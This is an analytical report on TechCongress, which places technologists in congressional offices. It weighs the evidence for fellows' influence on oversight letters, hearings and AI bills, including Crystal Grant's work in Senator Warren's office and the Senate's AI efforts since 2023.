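# TechCongress fellows' influence on US technology and AI legislation

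## What TechCongress fellows do and why their influence is hard to trace

TechCongress is a US nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices for about a year and pays them. Each fellow advises a member of Congress or committee staff on subjects such as privacy, online platforms, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

Travis Moore founded TechCongress in 2015. He had worked on Capitol Hill for six years and had been legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, according to *Travis Moore*, a profile by New America, the think tank that housed TechCongress until 2021. In an interview for New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021), Moore said he started the program because "I needed it when I was a congressional staffer."

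The first class, in January 2016, had two fellows: JC Cannon, who had spent 16 years at Microsoft, and John Costello, an analyst of Chinese defense and security. New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016) reports that more than 200 people had applied in three weeks. By mid-2026 the program had placed nearly 140 technologists, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026) by Aleena Khan, who manages TechCongress's programs and outreach. TechCongress (2026) says that equal numbers go to Democratic and Republican offices.

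In 2024 TechCongress also recruited for a one-time AI Safety Fellowship, designed to place technologists in federal agencies for a year to help carry out the 2023 executive order on AI. That work was in the executive branch, so it is not evidence of influence on legislation.

### A fellow's year

Applicants submit two essays, a technology policy memo and a résumé with their name removed. Reviewers read the first round without knowing who the applicants are, then conduct a 20-minute and a 45-minute interview and check references. Selection takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. In the 2027 cycle, early-career fellows have two to six years of experience and serve from January to October. Senior Fellows have at least eight years and stay through December. The program has come to use "technologist" loosely. It first looked for people with science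 and engineering degrees or experience, but Khan notes that it has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists.

Fellows begin the year with three weeks of orientation, where they learn how bills move, how committees divide up subjects, and how to write memos and oversight letters. They also visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies. In 2026, former fellows taught some of the sessions, and the orientation ended with an event on Capitol Hill where the new fellows met staff from offices that might take them on.

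TechCongress sends House and Senate offices the fellows' names and biographies rather than assigning fellows to offices. Either side can ask for an interview. The office then makes an offer much as it would to an intern, without clearing it with the program first, according to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*. The host office, which can be a member's personal office or a committee's staff, pays nothing, and ethics rules forbid it to add to the stipend. It also can't take TechCongress fellows two years in a row, because a fellow is not supposed to substitute for a regular employee.

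This matching process makes a fellow's influence hard to measure. A fellow who cares about data privacy will tend to choose an office that already works on it, and that office is more likely to want the fellow. If the office introduces a privacy bill six months later, it might well have done so without the fellow.

Once placed, a fellow reports to a senior staffer such as the legislative director. In a May 2026 job notice, TechCongress (2026) listed duties that include writing legislation, building coalitions, and preparing hearings, investigations and markups (the meetings where a committee amends a bill and votes on it). However, TechCongress tells applicants that many fellows spend their time reading bills, following the news, meeting outside groups and advising other staff, and that it is "honestly rare" to pass legislation during a fellowship. The short placement alone would make this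 rare, since a Congress lasts two years and an early-career fellow who reaches an office in late February and leaves in October has about eight months.

### How Congress makes a bill, a hearing and a letter

Only a member of Congress may introduce a bill, but the idea can come from almost anyone, including an aide, an agency, an interest group or a constituent. Nonpartisan lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel usually turn the proposal into legal text. House rules don't require members to use the office, but nearly all do, according to *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research agency. An aide explains what the member wants, and the lawyers write the bill, which may take several drafts. In the House, the sponsor then signs the bill and either files it electronically or puts it in a wooden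 box called the hopper. Cosponsors are named on the bill but don't sign it.

A technologist can be useful during those rounds of drafting. Someone who has built software may notice, for example, that a proposed definition of "automated decision system" would also cover a spreadsheet. Once introduced, the bill goes to a committee that receives far more bills than it can pursue, and the chair decides which of them get a hearing or a markup. Both chambers must then pass identical text before it reaches the president, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) sets out. Other people can rewrite the text at several of these points, so a sentence that a fellow wrote for the first version may not be in the final one.

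Hearings depend even more on staff. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) has a checklist that starts with a memo to the chair on why the committee should hold the hearing, what it should cover and who might testify. Once the chair approves, staff line up the witnesses, whom the chair formally invites by letter. Staff also write opening statements and assemble briefing books with background, summaries of testimony and suggested questions. A fellow on the committee's staff could do any of this. A fellow in a personal office can do less, mainly helping with the questions their own member will ask. Aides can also submit written questions after a hearing. *Getting Answers*, a tip sheet for congressional staff from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recommends this for complex questions and requests for data.

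Congress oversees agencies and companies through letters, hearings, investigations and reports. Most oversight concerns the executive branch, though the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) notes that the manual's lessons generally apply to private companies too. To produce a letter, an aide typically drafts a list of questions, more senior staff edit it, and one or more members sign. Because no committee has to vote, a letter is a natural project for a fellow with eight months, and TechCongress says its fellows have written oversight letters.

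A letter's force depends on who signs it. Committees can issue subpoenas, usually through the chair, though most Senate committees also require the senior minority member's consent. Everyone else in Congress can only ask for voluntary cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). So a company may answer a single senator's letter because it fears bad publicity, or it may not answer at all. If the company does change a practice, the letter is one of several possible causes.

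### Why the record is thin

All of these products go out under a member's name, partly by convention and partly for accountability, since voters elect the member and not the aide. Several aides usually work on each one, and hardly any of them are credited.

The drafting records that would show who asked for each change are confidential. The U.S. Code requires the House Legislative Counsel to keep an attorney-client relationship covering all its communications with members and committees. The Senate's drafters work under the same privilege, according to the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *About Us*. A researcher can see from two public versions of a bill that a definition changed, but not whether a fellow, a lobbyist or another senator's aide suggested the change.

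Senators sometimes thank staff by name. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, which investigated outside-funded fellows in general rather than TechCongress, identified two cases in which a senator had linked a fellow to a particular bill. Such information is typically not public. In one case, Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked a group of staffers, including Benjamin Reinke, a fellow paid by the American Nuclear Society, for their work on a 2016 energy bill. Public credit is rarely more specific than this, yet POGO could not tell which sections Reinke had worked on.

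Senate ethics filings don't have to list the bills or letters a fellow worked on. Under Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a supervisor must report who pays an outside-funded fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. The House had no reporting requirement when POGO checked, and the Senate kept its forms on paper in a Capitol Hill office.

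Senate ethics rules may also discourage offices from crediting fellows. Senate offices can host fellows only through programs that primarily benefit the fellow's education, which the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) contrasts with programs that are mainly a way to get the office's official work done. An office that announced that its fellow wrote a bill would raise the question of which kind of program the fellowship is.

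### What each kind of evidence can prove

Official documents are the most solid source, but they can leave a fellow's contribution unclear. The House Judiciary Committee's October 2020 staff report on competition in digital markets lists Anna Lenhart as "Technologist" but doesn't mention TechCongress. The program counts Lenhart as a 2020 fellow with the antitrust subcommittee, and Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Division Adds Staff to Tech Antitrust Investigation* relayed a report that a Congressional Innovation Fellow of that name had joined as a technical expert. Together, these sources establish that a fellow worked on the investigation's staff, but not which pages of the report, if any, Lenhart wrote.

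Some official mentions give even less detail. In the Congressional Record's *Privileges of the Floor* (2017), Senator Ron Wyden asks that "the technology fellow on my staff, Christopher Soghoian," be allowed onto the Senate floor. The entry shows that Soghoian worked for Wyden but not what he worked on.

Self-reports, meaning statements by a fellow or by TechCongress about what a fellow contributed, give much more detail. In the 2021 interview, Moore said that one fellow, whom he did not name, had organized the first congressional hearing on facial recognition, and that another, also unnamed, had written broadband funding worth "many billions of dollars" into a pandemic relief measure. Such accounts are useful because fellows know things about their own work that nobody outside the office can know. But Moore was recruiting applicants at the time, and "authored" can mean anything from writing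 a first draft to making a useful comment on someone else's. A self-report is much stronger evidence when it names the document, the date and the task, because a reader can then check at least part of it.

A placement match is weaker evidence. It means that an office produced a bill, letter or hearing on a fellow's assigned subject in the same months the fellow worked there. A match shows that the fellow had an opportunity to contribute, but it can't show authorship. Comparing dates can also rule claims out, since a fellow who arrived in March did not draft a letter sent in January. The way fellows and offices choose each other guarantees many matches even if fellows contribute nothing.

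Confidential interviews come closest to showing a fellow's influence, because a supervisor who has seen the drafts can say what would have happened without the fellow. The supervisor may also be franker if their name won't be published. But readers can't check the answer, and a supervisor who received a year of free help has some reason to describe the fellow's work generously.

Staffing counts record how many people with technical training work in Congress. They are relevant to Congress's technology capacity, meaning the people and bodies within it that can understand and act on technical questions, but they provide no information about any particular bill.

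In an invented example, a former security engineer joins a senator's office as a fellow in March, covering privacy. In May the senator sends a maker of doorbell cameras a letter with nine questions about who can view customers' footage. In fact, the fellow wrote four of the questions, a permanent aide wrote five, and the legislative director had planned the letter since the previous autumn. In August the company restricts its employees' access to footage.

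The official letter carries the senator's signature and lists the fellow as the contact for replies. A reader can tell that the fellow handled the letter, but could wrongly infer that the fellow wrote all of it. In a blog post the fellow writes, "I led a letter that got a company to change its practices." "Led" is generous, since the fellow wrote four of the nine questions, and the fellow can't know that the letter caused the change, because the company may already have been planning it. A placement match shows a privacy fellow and a privacy letter in the same office in the same spring, but it would show the same thing if the fellow had spent all of May on a different bill. The legislative director tells an interviewer in confidence that the letter would have gone out anyway, but that nobody else would have thought to ask about contractors' access. This is the most accurate of the four accounts,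 but the public can't connect it to the letter. The staffing count goes up by one if the office later hires the fellow, whether or not the letter achieved anything.

### Work after the fellowship

Some fellows move from the fellowship into paid congressional staff jobs, which is called a conversion. TechCongress counted 35 conversions by the end of its 2025 class. One of these fellows, Connor Sandagata, became a policy advisor to Senator Cynthia Lummis, covering AI and export controls among other subjects.

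From that point on, Congress pays the salary, and the person has years to learn the institution and see a bill through. Their later work may well matter more than anything they did as a fellow. It is evidence that the program supplies Congress with staff, but it doesn't show how much fellows get done during the fellowship. Accounts of the program's impact can easily mix work done during the fellowship with work done afterward, particularly when someone stays in the same office and works on the same subject.

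A document's date doesn't always show when the work was done. The House Judiciary Committee (2022) reissued the digital markets report as an official print almost two years after the original, with Lenhart still on the staff list. Going by the print's date alone would put work from the 2020 investigation in the wrong year. It is safer to start from the dates of the fellowship and check what the office was producing in those months.

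## Fellows' own accounts of privacy, platform and cybersecurity work, checked against official documents

Crystal Grant, a geneticist, began a fellowship in Senator Elizabeth Warren's oversight office in the summer of 2020. In *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Grant describes four oversight projects and what the federal government did as a result of three of them. Warren's letters to the agencies are public, so readers can check much of the account.

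Grant chose oversight over legislation because Democrats were then in the minority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. Grant worked on three bills, none of which was introduced.

That admission also shows that matching a bill to a fellow by placement can mislead. In September 2020, Warren introduced the Anti-Racism in Public Health Act with Representatives Barbara Lee and Ayanna Pressley. The bill came from Grant's office and field during the fellowship, but it can't be one of the three because Warren did introduce it.

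*Crystal Grant*, a short biography from the ACLU, where Grant later worked, confirms the placement in Warren's office. Neither the biography nor Grant's post gives the fellowship's end date, which matters for the last of the four projects.

### Race in clinical algorithms

Grant also worked on racial bias in clinical algorithms and says this work led the federal government to investigate the problem "for the first time." These algorithms are formulas that doctors use to interpret a test or estimate a risk, and some use the patient's race as an input. In 2020, for example, many hospitals still estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted the result for Black patients, which could make their kidney disease look milder than it was.

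On September 22, 2020, Warren, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, and Representative Lee wrote to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funds research on the quality of medical care. They cited a finding that nearly a third of Black patients would have been placed in a more severe category of kidney disease without the adjustment (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2020). They requested a review and asked seven questions, including whether the formulas rest on sound studies and whether they worsen care for patients of color.

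AHRQ agreed five months later and began with a public call for information, as Warren's office announced in *At Warren, Booker, Wyden, and Lee, Request, Federal Research Agency Will Review* (2021). The finished review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, came out in December 2023 and covers 58 studies. Of the 17 that looked at the effects of particular algorithms, 11 found that the algorithms perpetuated or worsened disparities, and five found that they may reduce them.

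AHRQ states that Congress asked for the review in September 2020 and that the review "responds to that request." Of all Grant's claims, this one has the strongest evidence that a letter led to agency action. The evidence for Grant's part in the letter is weaker because the letter names no staff and the claim rests on Grant's own account, although a geneticist would be an obvious person to assign it to.

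Others had also raised the issue first. The letter repeatedly cites a June 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had already gathered many of the same examples, and it lists hospitals that had dropped the kidney adjustment, one of them in 2017. Two of the letter's signers had written to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the agency that runs Medicare about biased health algorithms in December 2019, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*. The idea for the AHRQ letter could have come from either of their offices. The chair of the House Ways and Means Committee also wrote to medical societies about race in their formulas on September 3, 2020, according to the committee Democrats' *Clinical Algorithms Fact Sheet* (2020).

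So Grant was not the first person in Congress to raise the issue. AHRQ's review may still have been the first federal investigation of it, since a letter requesting an investigation doesn't mean that the agency conducted one.

### COVID death rates

Grant also says that research into the statistical methods of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) led the agency to correct "its miscalculated COVID mortality risk for people of color."

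COVID mostly killed older people, and white Americans are older on average than other groups, so a comparison that ignores age makes the racial gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that half of group A is old but only a fifth of group B. In group A, the virus kills 200 of every 100,000 old people and 10 of every 100,000 young people. In group B, it kills 400 and 20. The overall death rate is then 105 per 100,000 in group A and 96 in group B, so group B looks slightly safer even though its members die at twice the rate at every age. Age adjustment gives both groups the same mix of old and young. With group A's mix, group B's rate is 210, double group A's.

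Warren (2020) asked the CDC on November 10 to start adjusting for age. A CDC infographic had put the risk of death at 2.1 times the white rate for Black Americans and 1.1 times for Latino Americans. The letter contrasts these figures with an age-adjusted analysis by APM Research Lab, which put the risk at 3.2 times the white rate for both groups.

On December 2, Warren wrote on Twitter that the CDC "got our request" and had adjusted its official rates. KERA News (2020), a public radio station in Texas, reported that the revised figures showed Black and Latino people dying at almost three times the rate of white people.

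The CDC did what the letter asked within 22 days, which is fast for a federal agency, but the letter was not the only pressure on it. Nonprofit Quarterly notes that the revision followed challenges from several people, including Warren. The letter quotes a public health expert who had made the same point on Twitter in early October. It also quotes the CDC's earlier explanation of why unadjusted rates are a poor way to compare groups, so the agency already understood why rates should be adjusted.

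Warren had been pressing for racial data on COVID since March 2020, before Grant's fellowship began. "Miscalculated" is also a bit strong, because Warren's complaint was that the CDC had published a misleading measure, not that it had made an arithmetic error.

### Pulse oximeters

The evidence is weaker for Grant's claim about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Grant describes an in-depth review of studies of racial bias in medical devices, "resulting in the FDA taking action." Grant doesn't name a device, but the closest match is the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that uses light to estimate blood oxygen levels.

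Senators Warren, Booker and Wyden wrote to the FDA about oximeters in January 2021. On February 19 the agency warned the public that the devices can be inaccurate and named skin pigmentation as a factor. CBS News noted that the warning came nearly a month after the senators' letter.

The FDA gave a different reason. Its *Pulse Oximeter Accuracy and Limitations* (2021) attributes the concern to a recent study by Sjoding and colleagues, who found that oximeters missed low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Neither that document nor the press notice the FDA (2021) put out the same day mentions the senators.

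The senators drew on the same research, citing studies from 2005, 2007 and 2020 in their letter. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* reports that laboratory researchers had been testing the effect of skin pigment on oximeters well before the pandemic. We Count's *How a Popular Medical Device Encodes Racial Bias* notes that an essay in *Boston Review* had drawn wider attention to the problem and prompted a follow-up study. Published research can therefore explain both the letter and the warning. The letter may have led the FDA to act sooner, but the same study would have been available to the agency even if Warren's office had never written.

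The FDA also hadn't answered the letter 19 months later, Warren's office said in *Senators Warren, Booker, Markey, Wyden, and Duckworth Renew Request* (2022). The senators praised the warning but asked again for a study of oximeters already on the market.

FDA has taken much longer to go beyond a warning. Its *Pulse Oximeters* page lists expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and draft guidance in January 2025 on how manufacturers should test the devices. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the final version was still only a second-tier priority for the coming year.

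### Tenant screening

Grant's fourth project concerned companies that screen rental applicants for landlords. Grant claims to have done the work but reports no result.

The matching document is a March 1, 2021, letter to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), published by the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen (2021). The letter, signed by six Democratic senators, says that many screening companies use automated searches to collect court records, which are often inaccurate, and turn them into reports that may include a numerical recommendation. Without an end date for the fellowship, it isn't clear whether Grant was still in the office when the letter went out, though the research would have come earlier.

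Journalists had supplied much of the senators' case. The senators cited an investigation that The Markup and *The New York Times* had published the year before, according to The Markup's *Citing a Markup Investigation, Senators Question Regulators About Tenant Screening Oversight* (2021). The CFPB declined to comment on the letter. In 2023 it joined the FTC in asking the public about tenant screening, including the role of algorithms. That request came two years after the letter and was part of a government-wide effort on rental housing, so the letter was at most a distant influence.

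Warren's office would probably have sent some letters about biased algorithms without Grant. The office presented the tenant-screening letter as part of a series on biased technology, which included a November 2019 letter to the CFPB about alleged gender discrimination in Apple Card lending (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2021). Grant, who has a doctorate in genetics, is more likely to have affected which problems the office chose and how well it argued them. Work on the kidney formula and the age adjustment required someone comfortable reading medical research.

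### Chris Soghoian in Senator Wyden's office

Soghoian joined Wyden's office as a fellow in 2017 and stayed on as permanent staff. There is little official evidence of the fellowship. The 2017 request for floor privileges in the Congressional Record confirms that Soghoian worked there, and TechCongress lists Wyden among the senators who have hosted fellows. Neither source links Soghoian to a specific letter on cybersecurity or surveillance.

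A letter from the right year would show only that its date fits the fellow's placement in Wyden's office. Wyden was a prominent critic of government surveillance long before 2017, so his office would have produced that kind of letter anyway. A letter about a narrow technical flaw would more strongly suggest the fellow's involvement, because an office without a security specialist is less likely to notice such a flaw.

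Soghoian stayed on as congressional staff after his fellowship, so dates matter more for him than for Grant, who left Congress. Soghoian may have contributed a great deal to a letter that Wyden sent in 2019, but that would count as later staff work rather than fellowship work.

### Lars Erik Schönander and foreign ties in small-business research

Schönander became a fellow in January 2024 and worked for Senator Joni Ernst on the Senate Small Business Committee. The work centered on Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal program that pays small companies to do research and development.

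In another *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* post, Schönander describes doing data analysis that the committee had few other ways to get. Staff can ask the Congressional Research Service for help, but data science isn't its specialty. Schönander analyzed SBIR data to support the case for legislation, sorted through federal contract records for a colleague, and searched public sources for SBIR companies with risky foreign ties.

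According to Schönander, that search contributed to two public events. At a hearing in March, Ernst called out a company whose chief executive sat on the boards of several shell companies associated with a state-owned Chinese bank. In May, the office released a report on how the program vets companies, and Bloomberg, Politico and *National Review* covered it.

According to the account, Schönander "helped" find the companies and "worked on" the report, and the claimed result is good press for Ernst rather than a change in policy. A hearing transcript could confirm that Ernst made the accusation, and the report could confirm what the office found, but neither would necessarily show who did the research.

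The post doesn't give the year of the hearing or the report. If it was 2024, Schönander had been a fellow for only about two months at the time of the hearing. Schönander calls the report the product of "a year's worth of work," which fits May 2025 better. A fellowship of the usual length would have ended by then, so some of this work might have been done after it.

The legislation is even harder to trace. Schönander says that writing and rewriting bills took up most of the time spent on policy research, but names no bill. Even if Congress later tightened the SBIR program's foreign-risk rules, that alone wouldn't show that the changes included any of Schönander's text.

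### The program's list of achievements

TechCongress's list of what fellows have done gives much less detail than either Grant's or Schönander's post. TechCongress says fellows have "contributed to" several causes, then describes the contributions with verbs of very different strength.

TechCongress says fellows helped draft the House antitrust subcommittee's report on technology monopolies. This is the best documented of its claims and the most carefully worded. The report's staff list includes Anna Lenhart as "Technologist," which fits the claim well. Many people worked on the investigation, and "helped" doesn't credit the fellow with any particular chapter or specify how much the report would have differed without one.

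A larger claim is that fellows managed the investigation into the allegations of Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who gave internal company documents to Congress and the press in 2021. The list doesn't name the fellows or the committee, or give any dates. The host offices it names include the Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, which heard Haugen testify in October 2021, and the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. The claim could refer to a fellow placed in one of these offices, but confirming that would require a name and dates.

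Even then, a match wouldn't establish that the fellow managed the investigation. The fellow might have tracked documents, prepared questions and scheduled interviews while a senior aide made the decisions. People could disagree about whether to call that managing an investigation or assisting with one. A staff list or a statement from the subcommittee's staff director could help clarify the fellow's role.

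The list also credits fellows with "issuing" the recommendations of the House's Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. This is not literally true, because only the committee could issue its recommendations. A fellow may well have researched or drafted some of them, which would be a useful contribution and much easier to document.

The most ambitious phrase in the list is "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports from China's Xinjiang region because of forced labor there. "Driving" implies that the bill would have stalled or moved more slowly without the fellow, and the list includes no name, office or document to support that. Many people had to act for their own reasons before the bill became law, though a fellow could still have mattered a lot, for example by settling a dispute over the text or finding cosponsors.

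TechCongress makes a similar jump in describing Victoria Houed, a 2020 fellow in the office of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. TechCongress (2025) lists "achieving $7 billion for internet accessibility" among her key accomplishments. This may be the same episode as Moore's story of an unnamed fellow who wrote broadband money into a pandemic relief measure. Houed describes her role less definitely: "I got to be in the room when that happened, to make that happen." A colleague could confirm that she was in the room, but would also have to know what Pelosi's office would have asked for without her to credit her with the $7 billion.

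## Placement records and the Senate's AI work since 2023

The first item on TechCongress's list of achievements is "Helping organize the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee hearing with Open AI CEO Sam Altman." Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired that hearing on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman suggested that the government might require licenses and testing for AI models above a certain level of capability, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules.

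Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, led much of the Senate's later AI work that year. Between September and December they held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums, where senators met technology executives, researchers and advocates. In May 2024 the four published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on nonmilitary AI and left most of the rule-writing to committees. Other senators were already introducing AI bills.

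### Where the 2023 fellows worked

TechCongress announces each class's host offices in a short post. Its *Where They're Serving* names ten fellows for January 2023, and its *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) names nine more. Of these 19 people, 14 worked in the Senate. The June post says that the program would reach its goal of placing 24 technologists that year, so the two lists may be missing as many as five.

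Ten of the 19 portfolios mention AI. TechCongress also announced 19 fellows in 2022, ten in January and nine in June, and only one of their portfolios mentions AI. ChatGPT came out between the two sets of announcements. Each portfolio is only a line long, so a fellow could have worked on AI without the list mentioning it, but the jump from one to ten suggests that fellows were following Congress's new interest in AI more than creating it.

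### The Altman hearing

TechCongress doesn't say which fellow helped organize the hearing. The June 2023 class started too late, so a fellow serving at the time would probably have come from the January 2023 class, or from the June 2022 class if those fellowships ran a full year. Neither class's list shows anyone working for Blumenthal, for the subcommittee, or for its senior Republican, Josh Hawley.

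The nearest placement is Divya Goel's. She joined the Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee under Senator Amy Klobuchar in 2022, according to TechCongress. Klobuchar also sat on Blumenthal's subcommittee and questioned the witnesses, so Goel could have helped with those questions or suggested a witness, but this is a guess. Goel's listed subjects were competition, data privacy and broadband, and preparing one member's questions is a much smaller role than organizing a hearing.

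TechCongress's posts on its 2021 scholars and 2021 fellows list nobody in Blumenthal's office, and neither does the January 2022 list. TechCongress's *Where our Fellows Landed in Congress!* lists Collin Anderson there in 2018, working on cybersecurity and international human rights. TechCongress's *Collin Anderson* doesn't give the date Anderson left. If Anderson was still there in 2023, any help with the hearing would count as later staff work.

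The senators' opening remarks don't settle it either. Blumenthal began with a recording of a clone of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. He explained how the recording was made but didn't say who made it. A technologist on the staff might have, but by 2023 almost anyone could clone a voice with commercial software.

No listed placement matches the claim, but it could still be true. The lists may be incomplete, and a fellow working in another member's office can help with a hearing. "Helping organize" could also describe a fairly modest role.

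Jasmine Suarez, a January 2023 TechCongress fellow, worked on AI and other subjects for the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which held an AI hearing at the same time as Altman's. The witnesses included the AI researcher Lynne Parker and the law professor Daniel Ho. Stanford Law School describes that hearing as "arguably more important" than Altman's. Suarez's placement matches it better than any fellow's placement matches the Altman hearing, yet the program's list of achievements doesn't mention it.

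### Fellows in the working group's offices

By October 2023, Blumenthal's office had an AI fellow from a different program, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that pays technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the fellow had come straight from OpenAI, which raised conflict-of-interest questions. Blumenthal and Hawley had just proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. Blumenthal called it "a blueprint for a path forward," as quoted in his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. His spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow was working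 on the proposal.

The programs are easy to confuse, especially because their fellows sometimes train together. Photographs published by TechCongress show that Horizon fellows joined its class for a tour of Capitol Hill and a launch event in 2026.

The distinction matters most for the four senators behind the forums and the roadmap. Neither of TechCongress's 2023 lists shows a fellow in any of their offices. Politico found Horizon fellows in three of the four offices: Heinrich's, Rounds's and Young's. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had its own AI fellows in Heinrich's and Rounds's offices, according to Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023).

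| Senator | TechCongress, 2022 to early 2024 | Horizon, October 2023 | AAAS, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumer | None listed | None reported | None reported |
| Heinrich | Julie Lin, from mid-2022 | AI fellow | AI fellow |
| Rounds | None listed | AI fellow | AI fellow |
| Young | Evan DiPetrillo, from early 2024 | Biosecurity fellow | None reported |

Photographs from inside the September forum show that at least two Horizon fellows also attended, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds. Heinrich's fellow was probably Max Katz, a former Nvidia engineer whom Open Philanthropy lists as supporting both the office and the Senate AI Caucus. Their attendance doesn't show that they changed anything the senators later proposed. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the office's Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said that the biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement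 in AI policymaking."

TechCongress had some presence in these offices. Lin, a former Microsoft hardware engineer, joined Heinrich's staff in 2022 to work on AI, automation, broadband, cybersecurity and data privacy, and may still have been there when the Senate's AI push began in spring 2023. In an interview with TechCongress, Lin recalls working on technology education and workforce training but doesn't mention an AI bill. DiPetrillo joined Young's office in early 2024 to work on AI and national security, according to TechCongress. By then the forums were over and the roadmap was a few months from publication. DiPetrillo could have worked on late drafts, but a fellow who had been there since the previous summer would have had a much better chance to influence the roadmap.

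### Bills from offices with fellows

Members of Congress introduced more than a hundred AI bills in 2023 and 2024, so most offices that gave a fellow an AI portfolio were likely to produce a document that matched it. A fellow's influence is better judged by how closely their subject and dates fit the document, and by who else could have worked on it.

Of the placement records, Kelsey Ritchie Frierson's most closely matches the Senate's AI work. Frierson joined Senator John Thune's office in the June 2023 class, and the record lists AI as the only subject. That November, Thune introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act with Klobuchar and four other senators. The bill would have sorted AI systems by how much harm they could do. A company using AI to help decide who gets a job or a loan would have had to send the Commerce Department a transparency report. For riskier uses,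 such as running critical infrastructure, companies would have had to assess the risks and certify that they met federal standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

Frierson had a few months to work on the bill before Thune introduced it, and technical knowledge helps in drawing the line between risk categories. But the bill doesn't appear in the placement list. Thune had also been introducing legislation on online platforms' algorithms since 2019, and five other senators' offices had their own reasons to edit the text.

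One of those five was John Hickenlooper, whose office hosted another June 2023 fellow, Anita Rao, a software engineer who worked on AI, data privacy and telecommunications. Thune's bill therefore matches two fellows, and anyone counting matches would credit the program twice for it.

Rao's placement with Hickenlooper matches two pieces of the senator's own AI work. Hickenlooper chaired a Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI transparency on September 12, 2023, the same day as another of Blumenthal's AI hearings. Rao had been a fellow for about three months and worked in the senator's personal office, not on the committee's staff. The second match is the VET AI Act, which Hickenlooper introduced in July 2024. It would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators who check companies' claims about their AI systems. The Commerce Committee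 approved the bill within days, but it never became law.

A one-year fellowship that began in June 2023 would have ended before the VET AI Act was introduced. But Hickenlooper called for independent AI audits in a speech in February 2024, when Rao was probably still in his office, so work on the bill may have begun during the fellowship.

Sophie Song can't have originated Senator Ron Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act, because Wyden introduced versions of it in 2019 and 2022, before she joined his office in January 2023. This weakens the link between her placement and the bill, although she joined to work on privacy, labor and algorithmic accountability, and Wyden reintroduced the bill that September. The 2023 version would have required companies to assess automated systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets housing or credit, and to report to the Federal Trade Commission.

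B Cavello, an earlier fellow, has a better documented connection to a particular piece of legislative work. TechCongress's 2021 list gives Cavello almost the same portfolio in Wyden's office as Song's, with the first three subjects in the same order. This suggests that the office already had the work and handed it from one fellow to the next. In 2026 Cavello taught new fellows about the algorithmic accountability effort, which Cavello had supported, according to TechCongress's own account. TechCongress doesn't specify what Cavello wrote.

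Wyden had other help in 2023. Dylan Irlbeck, from the June class, covered AI for the majority staff of the Finance Committee, which Wyden chaired. About two weeks before the bill came out, Akin reported that Wyden's office had an AAAS fellow. The 2023 version died in committee. Wyden introduced a new Senate version on June 25, 2025, and Legisletter, a website that tracks bills, lists no later action on it.

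Wyden's office had TechCongress fellows in 2021, 2022 and 2023, despite the program's rule against an office hosting fellows two years in a row. Either the rule is newer than these placements or the program makes exceptions. Repeated placements could let fellows contribute to a bill over several Congresses, but they make it harder to tell who contributed what.

Suarez's committee worked on AI within the federal government. In 2023 its chair, Gary Peters, introduced the Transparent Automated Governance Act, which would have required agencies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system or when one had helped decide their case. Another Peters bill, the AI LEAD Act, would have required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Suarez was working there when both bills were introduced, and both fit a portfolio of AI and federal IT. Still, the committee already had experience in this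 area, since a Peters bill on AI training for federal employees had become law in October 2022.

Neither 2023 bill passed, but President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required agencies to have chief AI officers. Even if Suarez had drafted the AI LEAD Act, it would be hard to say whether the bill influenced the order or both drew on an idea already circulating.

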